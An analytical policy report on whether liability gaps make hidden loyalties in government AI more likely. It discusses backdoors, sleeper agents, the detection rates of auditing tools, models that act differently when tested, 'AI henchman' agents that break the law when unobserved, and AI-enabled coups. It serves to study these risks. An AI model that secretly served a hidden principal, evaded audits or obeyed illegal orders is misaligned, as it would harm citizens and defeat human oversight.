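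The AI may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions, but may not start new ones or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after it goes. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day, saying that doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

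About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that more companies still joined. By October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on.

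Suppliers came forward when Utah relaxed its rules on who may prescribe, though it did not relax the rules on who pays for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has a malpractice insurance policy for its AI, the first of its kind. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes this cover as part of the pilot's contract. So Doctronic entered the market without a promise of immunity, and an insurer was willing to take on some of the risk. This is only modest evidence against the deterrence hypothesis, because a start-up has less to lose in court than DuPont did.

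None of these pilots automated a government decision. Utah's earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Government Technology reports that the state's AI office doesn't focus on AI use inside state government. Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

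A state sandbox is less useful to a builder of benefits software. Selling such software requires no equivalent of a medical licence, and the rules that reserve decisions for human staff are often federal, like the one Michigan broke with MiDAS. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, and might cover some of these rules.

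### Sued, and still selling

Vendors' later contracts are a more direct test, because a company that has been sued knows what a lawsuit costs. CSG Government Solutions, one of the two vendors that settled the MiDAS case, began a new contract with Idaho on 24 April 2026, worth an estimated $1.2 million, according to Idaho Division of Purchasing's *CSG Government Solutions Inc*. That is ten times the larger MiDAS settlement. But Idaho is paying for procurement help and IT advice, not a system that accuses people of fraud, so the contract doesn't show that CSG would work on such a system again. It also doesn't show that CSG retreated to safer work, because CSG was already a consultancy when it worked on MiDAS.

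Deloitte's decision to replace MiDAS is better evidence. The firm agreed to build Michigan's new unemployment system in 2022, while FAST and CSG were still defendants. Liability should deter large, solvent firms like Deloitte first, and the customer was the same agency. Deloitte's contract may have protected it, and it may have expected to build a better system, but the lawsuit was not enough to deter it from taking the job.

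Fujitsu also continued to win British government work after the 2019 ruling on Horizon's bugs. Parliament's Treasury Committee later counted about £1.4 billion of new contracts with public bodies linked to the Treasury. In January 2024, soon after a television drama turned the scandal into a national outrage, Fujitsu said it would stop bidding for most new government work while the public inquiry continued. Its reputation had collapsed, although its legal position had changed little that month.

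These companies all stayed in the market, and contract databases don't record those that never bid. Still, suppliers of implant materials said in surveys and Senate hearings that lawsuits were driving them out, but vendors of government decision systems have made no comparable public complaint.

### Builders that said no

Some builders have refused government uses, usually giving reasons other than liability. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The government ordered agencies to stop using the company's products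 and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Fear of damages is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal. The company was giving up revenue and provoking its customer, and as a military supplier it would have had a better chance than most builders of claiming a contractor defence. Still, a worry that a weapon will kill the wrong people is hard to separate completely from a worry about being blamed for it. The refusal left room for a competitor, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day.

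Something similar happened with face recognition. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a national law governed the technology. The companies cited civil rights and the lack of regulation. Police bought the software from other companies, and Detroit police were still using it when they arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

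Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photos from the internet, is the clearest case of a builder that held back because of lawsuits. An Illinois law lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation when a company collects their faceprints without consent. After people sued, Clearview said in May 2020 that it would cancel the accounts of its private customers everywhere and of all its customers in Illinois, including the police. In a 2022 settlement it agreed not to sell its database to most American businesses, and to stay out of Illinois for five years. Liability deterred sales in Illinois, where the law was strict, but Clearview kept selling to police in other states, and liability left them as its main market.

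### Higher prices, or software that only advises

Outright refusals over liability seem rare, but vendors might raise their prices instead. Nobody seems to have compared what vendors charge under different liability rules, and the difference could be too small to notice. Suppose a vendor expects one lawsuit like the MiDAS case for every ten contracts, and each lawsuit costs $5 million in legal fees plus the $180,000 settlement. The vendor would need to add $518,000 to each contract, or about 1% of the $47 million price of MiDAS. An agency could easily mistake that for ordinary variation between bids. The increase would be much larger if the vendor also had to allow for the risk of a class action.

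Builders have a legal reason to call their products advice, as Workday has done in court. But someone other than the builder may require a human to sign off. Utah requires a doctor to approve Doctronic's prescription renewals in the first phase, and whoever signs a prescription is normally responsible for the consequences. If Doctronic moves to the third phase on similar insurance terms, that would suggest the doctor's signature was there for safety. If its insurer withdraws, or the company chooses to stay in the first phase after the state has cleared it to move on, liability would be the better explanation.

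The EU's new product liability rules will allow a broader test of whether liability changes builders' behavior, because they cover injury but not purely financial loss. If liability matters much to builders, sellers of software for ambulance dispatch or hospital triage will probably start to charge public bodies more, ask them for indemnities, or insist that a person sign off on decisions. Sellers of benefits software will probably change much less, because their mistakes mostly cost people money.

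## Could a hidden loyalty be found and proved?

Liability can deter a builder from hiding a loyalty in a government's AI system only if someone could discover the loyalty and prove in court who put it there. Audits find some planted behaviours and miss many others, and even a successful audit may not show who planted the behaviour.

### What makes a loyalty hidden

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper and research agenda, calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful person.

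Suppose a state uses a model to choose which care homes to inspect, and the model leaves out homes that belong to one chain. If this preference were in the published rules, the loyalty would be open, and families and newspapers could object. According to the position paper, public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with open loyalties, but hidden ones also need technical defences.

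*AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes hidden loyalties from cruder kinds of tampering. The report treats systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, as the least worrying because standard tests can find it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears. A sophisticated hidden loyalty needs no trigger and affects the model's behaviour in many situations. In the care home example, a backdoor might spare any home whose file contained a certain code, while a model loyal to the chain would also spare a home the chain had bought last week, even without the code. The categories overlap, since a backdoor that serves one chain is a narrow kind of hidden loyalty.

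The same favouritism could be an accident. If inspectors had neglected the chain for years and the builder trained the model on their records, the model might learn to neglect it too. The residents would be no safer, even though nobody had planted the favouritism. A deliberate loyalty has a beneficiary, so investigators can start by listing the likely beneficiaries and testing for each one.

A builder or operator could also put a loyalty in the system prompt, the text an operator adds to every conversation. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping platform that secretly instructs its AI agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty of loyalty to the customer, but that duty does not seem to apply to software. A judge could read a system prompt because it is written in ordinary language, but a model's weights, the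 billions of numbers it learns in training, are much harder to interpret.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Simon Willison, a programmer, asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians. Grok searched Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel".

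xAI said that it had not intended this. By its account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but it also knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the system prompt. Willison had found no instruction in the prompt to consult Musk, and he also thought that the behaviour was probably unintended.

Accident is a plausible explanation, but a company that had planted the behaviour could also have called it an accident. Outsiders would need xAI's training records to tell the difference. They noticed the behaviour only because the app displayed Grok's searches. A model that had absorbed Musk's opinions in training would not have needed to look them up.

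It can be hard to learn who was responsible even when the cause is known. In May 2025, for example, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and said when it was made, but didn't publicly name who made it.

### What audits can find

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, planted an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and didn't find it. One failure doesn't prove that questioning never works, but most people harmed by a government system would have even less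 access than the fourth team.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger contest with an AI investigator instead of human teams. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses about a model was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary questioning and 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write a wide range of prompts. Averaged across tools, its success rate ranged from 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest.

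Tools that examined the models' internal workings did worse than the best questioning tools. The successful teams in the 2025 exercise were human experts who also had the training data, which may explain why that result seems to conflict with this one. The AI investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weak by the standards of late 2026, so a newer model might do better. Real hidden loyalties might also be harder to find than these planted behaviours. Experiments in 2026 found that audits that only question a model do not reliably detect hidden loyalties.

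A newer method detects a hidden aim from answers that look harmless. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a model to harbour a secret desire to harm the user but to act helpfully, then removed any answers that looked suspicious. He gave the rest to a base model, an AI model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. For each answer, he calculated

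log *P*(answer | secretly harmful assistant) − log *P*(answer | ordinary assistant),

where *P* is the probability that the base model gives the answer after reading that description of the assistant. He then added up the results. Tiny differences accumulate: if each of 30 answers is 10% likelier under the first description, the whole set is about 17 times likelier.

Given 30 answers from a secretly harmful assistant and 30 from an ordinary one, the method ranked the two assistants correctly about 94% of the time. GPT-4.1, asked to tell them apart, did no better than chance. A base model from a different company did nearly as well as the original, so an auditor might not need the builder's help. But Amram used small models and set the hidden aim with a prompt, and a prompted aim may be easier to detect than one learned in training. The auditor also has to describe the suspected aim in advance,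 though this is less of a problem for a hidden loyalty because the number of plausible beneficiaries is limited.

Another approach is to train a language model to read a model's weights directly. *Weight Oracles* (2026) proposes this because methods that study a model's outputs or internal activity can't easily find a backdoor unless the auditor already knows the trigger. The training examples were harmless flaws, so even a method that detects them might miss a loyalty that someone had tried to conceal.

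### From a pattern to a culprit

Suppose the care home model sends inspectors to 10% of homes each year. One chain has 200 homes, so it should get about 20 inspections, but it gets 12. A fair model would produce a number that low by chance about 3% of the time. If the state has 40 chains of that size, at least one will probably get 12 or fewer inspections even if the model is fair.

An auditor with a copy of the model could get much better evidence by running 10,000 files through it twice, changing only the owner's name. If the model chose 1,000 homes under other names and 600 under the chain's name, luck would not be a credible explanation. A human inspector can't be tested this way, because no one can judge the same 10,000 files again with no memory of the first time. The test works only if the model doesn't recognise it and behave differently.

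The result would prove favouritism but not the intent that a fraud conviction requires. The builder could reply that the model had learned the favouritism from old inspection records.

A prosecutor couldn't rely on a confession from the model either. One tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested was supposed to make models more honest, but it often led them to falsely admit to misbehaviour, which misled the investigator.

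If someone did plant the loyalty, investigators would still have to find out who. An executive could have given the instruction orally, and the engineers who carried it out might not have known its purpose. An outsider could also have tampered with the training data. Even if investigators correctly identified the culprit, there might be no trial. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), an insider would risk criminal prosecution, while a foreign state would risk diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions.

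A victim who sues for fraud in federal court must describe the fraud in detail in her complaint, usually before she can demand the builder's documents. But the details are in those documents, which the builder may call trade secrets. A judge can order the builder to disclose them only if the case has not already been dismissed.

The builder could then attack the expert's methods. When federal judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence, they consider the method's error rate and whether other experts accept it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that an automated auditor's results depended heavily on how they set it up. When they gave the auditor transcripts of a model's earlier tests, the model's average score for cheating on coding tasks rose in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Much of the effect remained when they supplied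 only a short summary of the test. They did not test for hidden loyalties, but a defence expert could use the same weakness to produce a more favourable audit.

Evidence may also disappear. Builders often replace their models, and nobody can rerun the files through the version that chose the care homes unless someone kept it. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but routine deletion before then may be lawful. Records of how officials used a system can be as hard to get. In September 2026, Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announced a suit on behalf of a news organisation, The War Horse, over the Defense Department's refusal to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI.

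### Tests the public can't see

The US government can examine models that a private plaintiff can't. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing unit, evaluate their models before release. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a June 2026 executive order then called for a classified process to decide which models are advanced enough to need special review. It also called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to those models.

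The public sees little of this work. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of the order. NIST later listed a CAISI assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, so publication did not stop completely.

In August an unnamed White House official said the framework was finished and unclassified, but that the government would not "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for it. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

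On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document containing the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. It cited the national security exemption, among other grounds. That exemption covers only classified material, so citing it is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August unless the government has since classified the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

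Even if Protect Democracy wins its suit, the public may not learn whether the government tests for hidden loyalties, because it doesn't ask for the classified benchmarks. A secret test could still protect people by leading an agency to reject a model. But it would be little use to someone a model has already harmed, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep sensitive evidence out of court. Officials might also prefer not to look for a loyalty that benefits them, which is one reason for proposals to give independent evaluators access.

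### What Volkswagen's software left behind

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

Outsiders discovered the pollution without seeing the code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads, expecting to show that they were clean. The engineers tested two Volkswagens and a BMW. The BMW generally met the emissions limit, but one of the Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the limit.

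After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the software. California's regulators tested the cars again and found that they still polluted too much. State and federal regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. In August 2015 an employee told a California official about the cheating, against his managers' instructions. The company formally admitted it the next month.

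Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. One of the charges was obstruction of justice, because employees had deleted thousands of documents. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software and then cooperated with prosecutors, received 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, received seven years. In Germany, a court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, a suspended sentence in 2023. Another German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers in 2025 and sentenced two to prison. American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial began in September 2024 and stopped within weeks because of his health.

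A hidden loyalty in an AI model's weights would be harder to prove than Volkswagen's cheating. The law limited nitrogen oxide emissions, so anyone with the right equipment could show that a car exceeded the limit, but no law says how often a model should inspect a particular chain of care homes. Volkswagen's cheating also depended on explicit instructions, which computer scientists later found in the cars' software under a label suggesting they concerned engine noise. Someone had to write those instructions, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for them. A model's weights contain no line that reads "spare this chain", and training on biased records could produce similar weights by accident. The cars also stayed on the road for years, where anyone could rent and test one, while a builder can replace a model on its own servers overnight.

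Still, the engineers in West Virginia didn't need to understand the software to expose the problem. They showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, the regulators refused to accept the company's excuses, and an employee talked. The same could happen with an AI model, as long as someone outside the company can compare the model's real decisions with its test results. The regulators could also threaten to keep Volkswagen's new cars off the market and, unlike an agency that has relied on a model for years, they had little reason to protect the company.

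## Does the accountability gap make hidden loyalties more likely?

The accountability gap probably discourages a builder from planting a hidden loyalty to itself, matters little to a foreign state, and makes it easier for a senior official to obtain a secretly loyal system. No confirmed case of a hidden loyalty in a government's AI system appears to be public, so these conclusions rest mostly on reasoning about incentives. The available evidence comes from court rulings, experiments on AI models and the behaviour of human officials.

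| Whom the system would serve | Motive | Means | Legal risk | Who has reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its builder | Sales, lenient regulation, power for an executive | Control of the training | High | The government and competitors |
| A senior official | Favours for allies, harm to opponents, staying in office | An order to the builder, or pressure on it | Low for a president, higher for anyone else | Congress, courts and journalists, who can't easily test the model |
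| An outsider, such as a foreign state | Intelligence, sabotage | Tainted training data, a recruited employee, hacking | Low for people abroad | The government and the builder |

### A builder that serves itself

Suppose an agency asks a chat model to compare bids from software companies, and the model slightly favours products that run on its maker's cloud service. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains why such small nudges could matter. In August 2025 the federal government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and officials now use these models to draft memos and do background research. A model that lists policy options has to put one first. Since many offices use the same few models, a handful of companies could tilt thousands of minor decisions at once.

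The builder is best able to plant a hidden loyalty, but it also faces the greatest legal risk. The contractor defence would not help it, because the government never asked for the loyalty. If the builder had assured the agency that its model was neutral, it could face fraud charges. It could also face a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and gives whistleblowers a share. An engineer who knows about the loyalty could therefore make money by reporting it.

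These penalties deter only if someone finds the loyalty and proves who planted it. If a loyalty would earn the builder $10 million and a proven case would cost it $100 million, planting it pays unless the combined chance of detection and proof is above 10%. In the AuditBench tests, an AI investigator using ordinary questioning found planted behaviours 35.5% of the time. If a court then found proof of intent in one case out of five, the combined chance would be about 7%, too low to deter the builder. With the best tool, which succeeded 58% of the time, it would be nearly 12%, which is high enough. Apart from the two success rates, these figures are invented, and real loyalties may be harder to find than the behaviours planted for the tests. But the example shows that a heavy penalty achieves little without a good audit.

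The government as a whole has reason to run those audits, because it is cheated if a model it bought favours the maker. The official who bought the model has less reason, since he won't be held liable for a bad choice and may look foolish if an audit exposes one.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, nevertheless considers leaders of AI companies the most likely people to plant a secret loyalty. Its reasons concern opportunity rather than law. It said that secretly inserting a loyalty into a prominent model would have been very difficult in April 2025, because the technical work involved so many people that someone would notice. But if AI systems did the research, a chief executive could order them to insert the loyalty. Each generation of models could then pass it to the next, with no engineer who might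 refuse or report it. This forecast depends on AI doing the work of AI researchers, which is closer to happening now than it was in April 2025.

### An outsider

A foreign state would have to corrupt the model from a distance or recruit someone who works on it. In a 2024 experiment described by the Foundation for American Innovation, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. According to the foundation, a surprisingly small number of tainted documents can plant such a trigger. This is experimental evidence that a model can be corrupted, but only with triggers, which are cruder than a loyalty that affects everything a model does.

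The accountability gap has little effect on an outsider's decision to plant a hidden loyalty, because a foreign intelligence officer neither needs qualified immunity nor fears a product liability suit. Builder liability may still help a little by giving companies a reason to guard their training data and vet their staff. Here the builder's interests match the government's, since neither gains from a model that serves a rival state.

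### People who can refuse

A senior official who wants something illegal done usually needs other people to do it. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that the law restrains leaders largely through those people. The leader may have immunity, but a subordinate who carries out an illegal order can go to prison. The two main federal statutes against officials who violate people's rights carry penalties up to death. The subordinate has a strong reason to refuse, because his employer can pay any damages he owes but can't serve his sentence for him.

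An AI agent doesn't have that reason. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and has no built-in commitment to the law. Its main reason to obey the law is to keep its user out of trouble, so it would break the law whenever it predicted that nobody would find out. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of agents at the tax authority that choose the president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of the decision. A human auditor given the same instruction could keep the email as evidence.

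In another of the paper's examples, a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight insults a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden under Section 1983, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI system, the paper concludes that he can sue nobody, because software is not a "person" under the statute, the medical staff believed the forged note, and the state has sovereign immunity. This goes too far, because it leaves out the builder. A company that sold the system could face a product liability claim, and such claims work best for physical injury. The prisoner could also try to sue the officials who put the system in charge, as MiDAS's victims did. But if the state wrote the software itself, he might well have no one to sue, and an official who wanted the medicine stopped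 would not have to persuade a subordinate to do it.

The legal half of this argument is solid, since prosecutors can charge subordinates but not software. There is much less evidence that people refuse because they fear prosecution. According to the federal indictment of Donald Trump, after the 2020 election he pressed the acting attorney general to send several states a letter about supposed election fraud, and threatened to replace him when he resisted. The letter never went out, but the acting attorney general may have resisted because he thought it was wrong, whether or not he feared prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves cite research finding that an important reason people obeyed the law was that they accepted what it required. Many subordinates don't refuse. Australia's Robodebt went ahead although government lawyers had advised that its method was unlawful, and Volkswagen's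 engineers wrote the cheating software.

Even a weak tendency to refuse can matter when a scheme needs many people. Suppose it needs 20, each with a 5% chance of stopping it by refusing or talking. The chance that none of them stops it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If software replaces 18 of them, the chance that neither of the other two stops it is about 90%. In reality people don't decide independently, because leaders choose loyal staff and one refusal can encourage another. Copies of the same AI model are even less independent, since they will probably all obey an order or all refuse it.

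So the argument depends on how the developer trained the agent. An agent that doesn't fear punishment can still refuse illegal orders, and the paper notes that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. If a government openly buys obedient henchmen, their loyalty isn't hidden. A system has a hidden loyalty if officials present it as law-abiding and it passes its tests, but it obeys one person when he asks for something illegal.

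### What *Trump v. United States* protects

Presidents have more protection from prosecution than any other American official. *Trump v. United States* (2024) held, six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity for using powers that the Constitution gives only to the president. He has at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge poses no "dangers of intrusion on the authority and functions of the Executive Branch". He has no immunity for unofficial acts. Judges may not consider his motives when deciding whether an act was official, and prosecutors may not use testimony about immune acts to prove other crimes.

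No court has applied these rules to an AI system, but some applications seem fairly clear. Suppose a president orders the Justice Department to use a model that never recommends investigating his donors. He would probably have absolute immunity, because the Court treated decisions about whom to investigate as his alone and held that the immunity applies even if the investigations are alleged to be shams. If he ordered the housing department to use a model that steers grants towards his supporters, his immunity would more likely be presumptive, because Congress shares control of spending. If, as a candidate, he asked a company to make its public chatbot favour him, he would probably have no immunity.

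A cabinet secretary or governor who gave any of these orders would not have a president's immunity. An official below the president who secretly arranged for a loyal system could go to prison, so for these officials the accountability gap is limited to civil suits.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that a president who ordered the Navy's Seal Team 6 to assassinate a political rival would be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues adapt the example to 2032. A president behind in the polls sends a secret order to a team of military AI agents, which hack her opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan. The agents imitate foreign hackers' coding style to hide who did it. Members of the real Seal Team 6 would have a legal duty to refuse such an order and could face murder charges if they obeyed.

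Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling would protect that president. Ned Foley, a law professor writing in Lawfare, argued that Chief Justice Roberts's opinion doesn't justify the critics' fears. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this may not matter in practice, because a president who finds the dissent's reading plausible might act on it, even if a court would later reject it.

Some scholars think the immunity changes little. *How Important Is Presidential Immunity* (2025) points out that nobody had prosecuted a president for such conduct before Trump. A sitting president controls federal prosecutors, his successor may pardon him or fear looking vindictive, and many presidents leave office old. The paper argues that prosecution was "at best a weak deterrent" even before the ruling, and that the criminal liability of subordinates is a more important check. In *The Relative Insignificance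 of the Immunity Holding in Trump v. United States*, Goldsmith (2024) also expects the immunity to matter less than critics claim, and thinks the Court's statements about the president's exclusive powers matter more. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) similarly argues that the ruling matters more for presidential power than for Trump's own case.

If they are right, the ruling itself adds little to the danger of hidden loyalties, but there is more reason to worry about automation, because AI agents would replace the subordinates who were the main check all along.

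Pardons already weaken that check. A president can promise to pardon a subordinate for a federal crime, and Sotomayor's dissent quotes a 19th-century decision describing the pardon power as "granted without limit". She also lists taking a bribe for a pardon among the acts for which a president would now be immune. The subordinate would still have to worry about state charges and whether the president will keep his word. A president who used software instead would not have to promise a pardon, because software can't be prosecuted.

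### Coups with fewer people

Forethought considers the extreme case, in which seizing power requires no human cooperation. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom may refuse. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, but someone still had to persuade the soldiers. If robots and AI agents did this work, one person might be able to seize power without persuading anybody.

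Forethought distinguishes systems that are openly loyal to a leader from those that are secretly loyal. For open loyalty, it imagines robots that the military has trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first, because war seems close and nobody has time to settle it. Secretly loyal robots would pass every test until their real master gave the order. A leader who can get open loyalty has less need for secrecy. Secrecy becomes useful where a legislature, a court or the press would block an openly loyal system, so stricter rules could lead an ambitious official to seek secret loyalty instead.

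The report cites historical coups and the sleeper-agent experiments, but its scenarios come from reasoning about what could happen. They also assume that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as cyber offence and military planning, and most assume that governments have deployed it widely.

Liability can deter someone who wants a small advantage, such as lighter inspections for a friend's company, because he expects that the courts will still be able to hold him liable. Someone planning a coup expects to control the courts, so he doesn't need immunity. The accountability gap matters for coups mainly because it may speed up automation, which would reduce the number of people who could refuse to take part.

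### Who tests the president's model?

The executive branch has the staff, access and motive to detect a system's hidden loyalty to its builder or a foreign power. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this motive disappears when the loyalty is to the executive itself. The federal bodies able to test the most advanced models, such as CAISI and the National Security Agency, are all part of the executive branch. An official who had arranged for a loyal model would have good reason not to look for that loyalty and might choose the people who do the testing.

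The AI companies, meanwhile, depend on the executive. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The executive also enforces antitrust law, decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy, and issues export licences for AI chips. (The last of these matters mostly for data centres abroad, since an American company needs no export licence to install chips at home.)

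The commentary cites a precedent from the pandemic, when Biden administration officials pressed social media companies to remove posts the officials considered misinformation and publicly raised the possibility of changing the companies' legal protections. Two lower courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The current administration's treatment of Anthropic is better evidence about AI. It labeled the company a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. This shows that the government will punish an AI company for refusing its demands, but also that a company may refuse them anyway.

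A company might also give the executive what it wants without being asked. If government business depends on pleasing an evaluator, a lab has reason to guess what the evaluator prefers and train the model accordingly. The model might then criticize the president's record more gently than anyone else's. Nobody would have given an order, so there would be no record of one to find, and it isn't obvious what crime a prosecutor could charge. The commentary offers no example of a lab doing this. The possibility is only an inference, though a reasonable one, from how regulated companies behave.

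### An order in writing

Now suppose the official does give an order. The head of a safety agency wants to protect three factories that belong to his friends. He instructs the builder of the agency's inspection model to give a low risk score to any factory in a certain county that opened before 1995 and has 40 to 60 employees. Only the three factories fit, but the rule looks like ordinary policy. The builder follows it exactly, the inspectors stay away, and a worker dies in a fire.

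The builder has a good contractor defence because the agency ordered the rule in a precise specification and approved it, and the software did what the specification required. It would have no such defence if it had invented the same rule to help its own investors. The government's immunity for policy choices may also cover the agency. The worker's family would have to prove that the agency head acted corruptly, and even then it might recover nothing from the builder. A loyalty the agency orders can therefore be safer for the builder than one it invents itself, at least in a civil suit. This conclusion rests on doctrine alone, because no court seems to have considered a case like this.

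The duty to warn may not help the family much. It covers dangers that the supplier knows about and the government doesn't, and here the agency head knew more than anyone. A builder that noticed which factories fit the rule could say it had nothing to tell him. A judge might answer that a corrupt official acts for himself, so his knowledge doesn't count as the government's, and that the builder should have told the agency's inspector general. A builder that never asked why the rule was so specific would be in a better position than one that worked it out.

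A more serious limit is that *Yearsley* doesn't cover illegal instructions. An order to cut off benefits to the president's critics would plainly violate the Constitution, so it would give the builder no protection. The builder is safest when an order is lawful on its face and its purpose is hidden, as in the factory example, or when the law is unclear.

The builder also can't rely on the government to defend it. *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that in *GEO Group v. Menocal* the United States filed a brief supporting the detainees against its own contractor. A new administration might be even less willing to defend a rule that its predecessor had planted. The contractor defence concerns civil suits, and a builder that knowingly helped an official violate people's rights could face criminal charges as his partner. Federal prosecutors work for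 the executive, however, and might not bring those charges until power changed hands. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years, which is longer than one presidential term but shorter than two.

FBT Gibbons advises contractors to keep a record of what the government directed "at the specification level", because their defences now depend on it. A builder that takes this advice will want any suspicious order in writing, which is what an investigator needs to prove who wanted the loyalty. The official would rather give the order orally, but that would give a cautious company a reason to refuse. So the rule that protects the builder also makes a loyalty ordered by an official harder to hide, unless the document is classified. The builder may then have a record that the public and the courts can't see.

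### Why the gap could also help

A builder that can lose a lawsuit has reasons to refuse bad orders, keep records and test its product. The best evidence for this comes from medical devices, where companies that had faced major litigation introduced safer products. It is less certain that liability would make AI companies search for hidden loyalties. A test result that shows a problem can become evidence against the company, so its lawyers might prefer that it not run the test.

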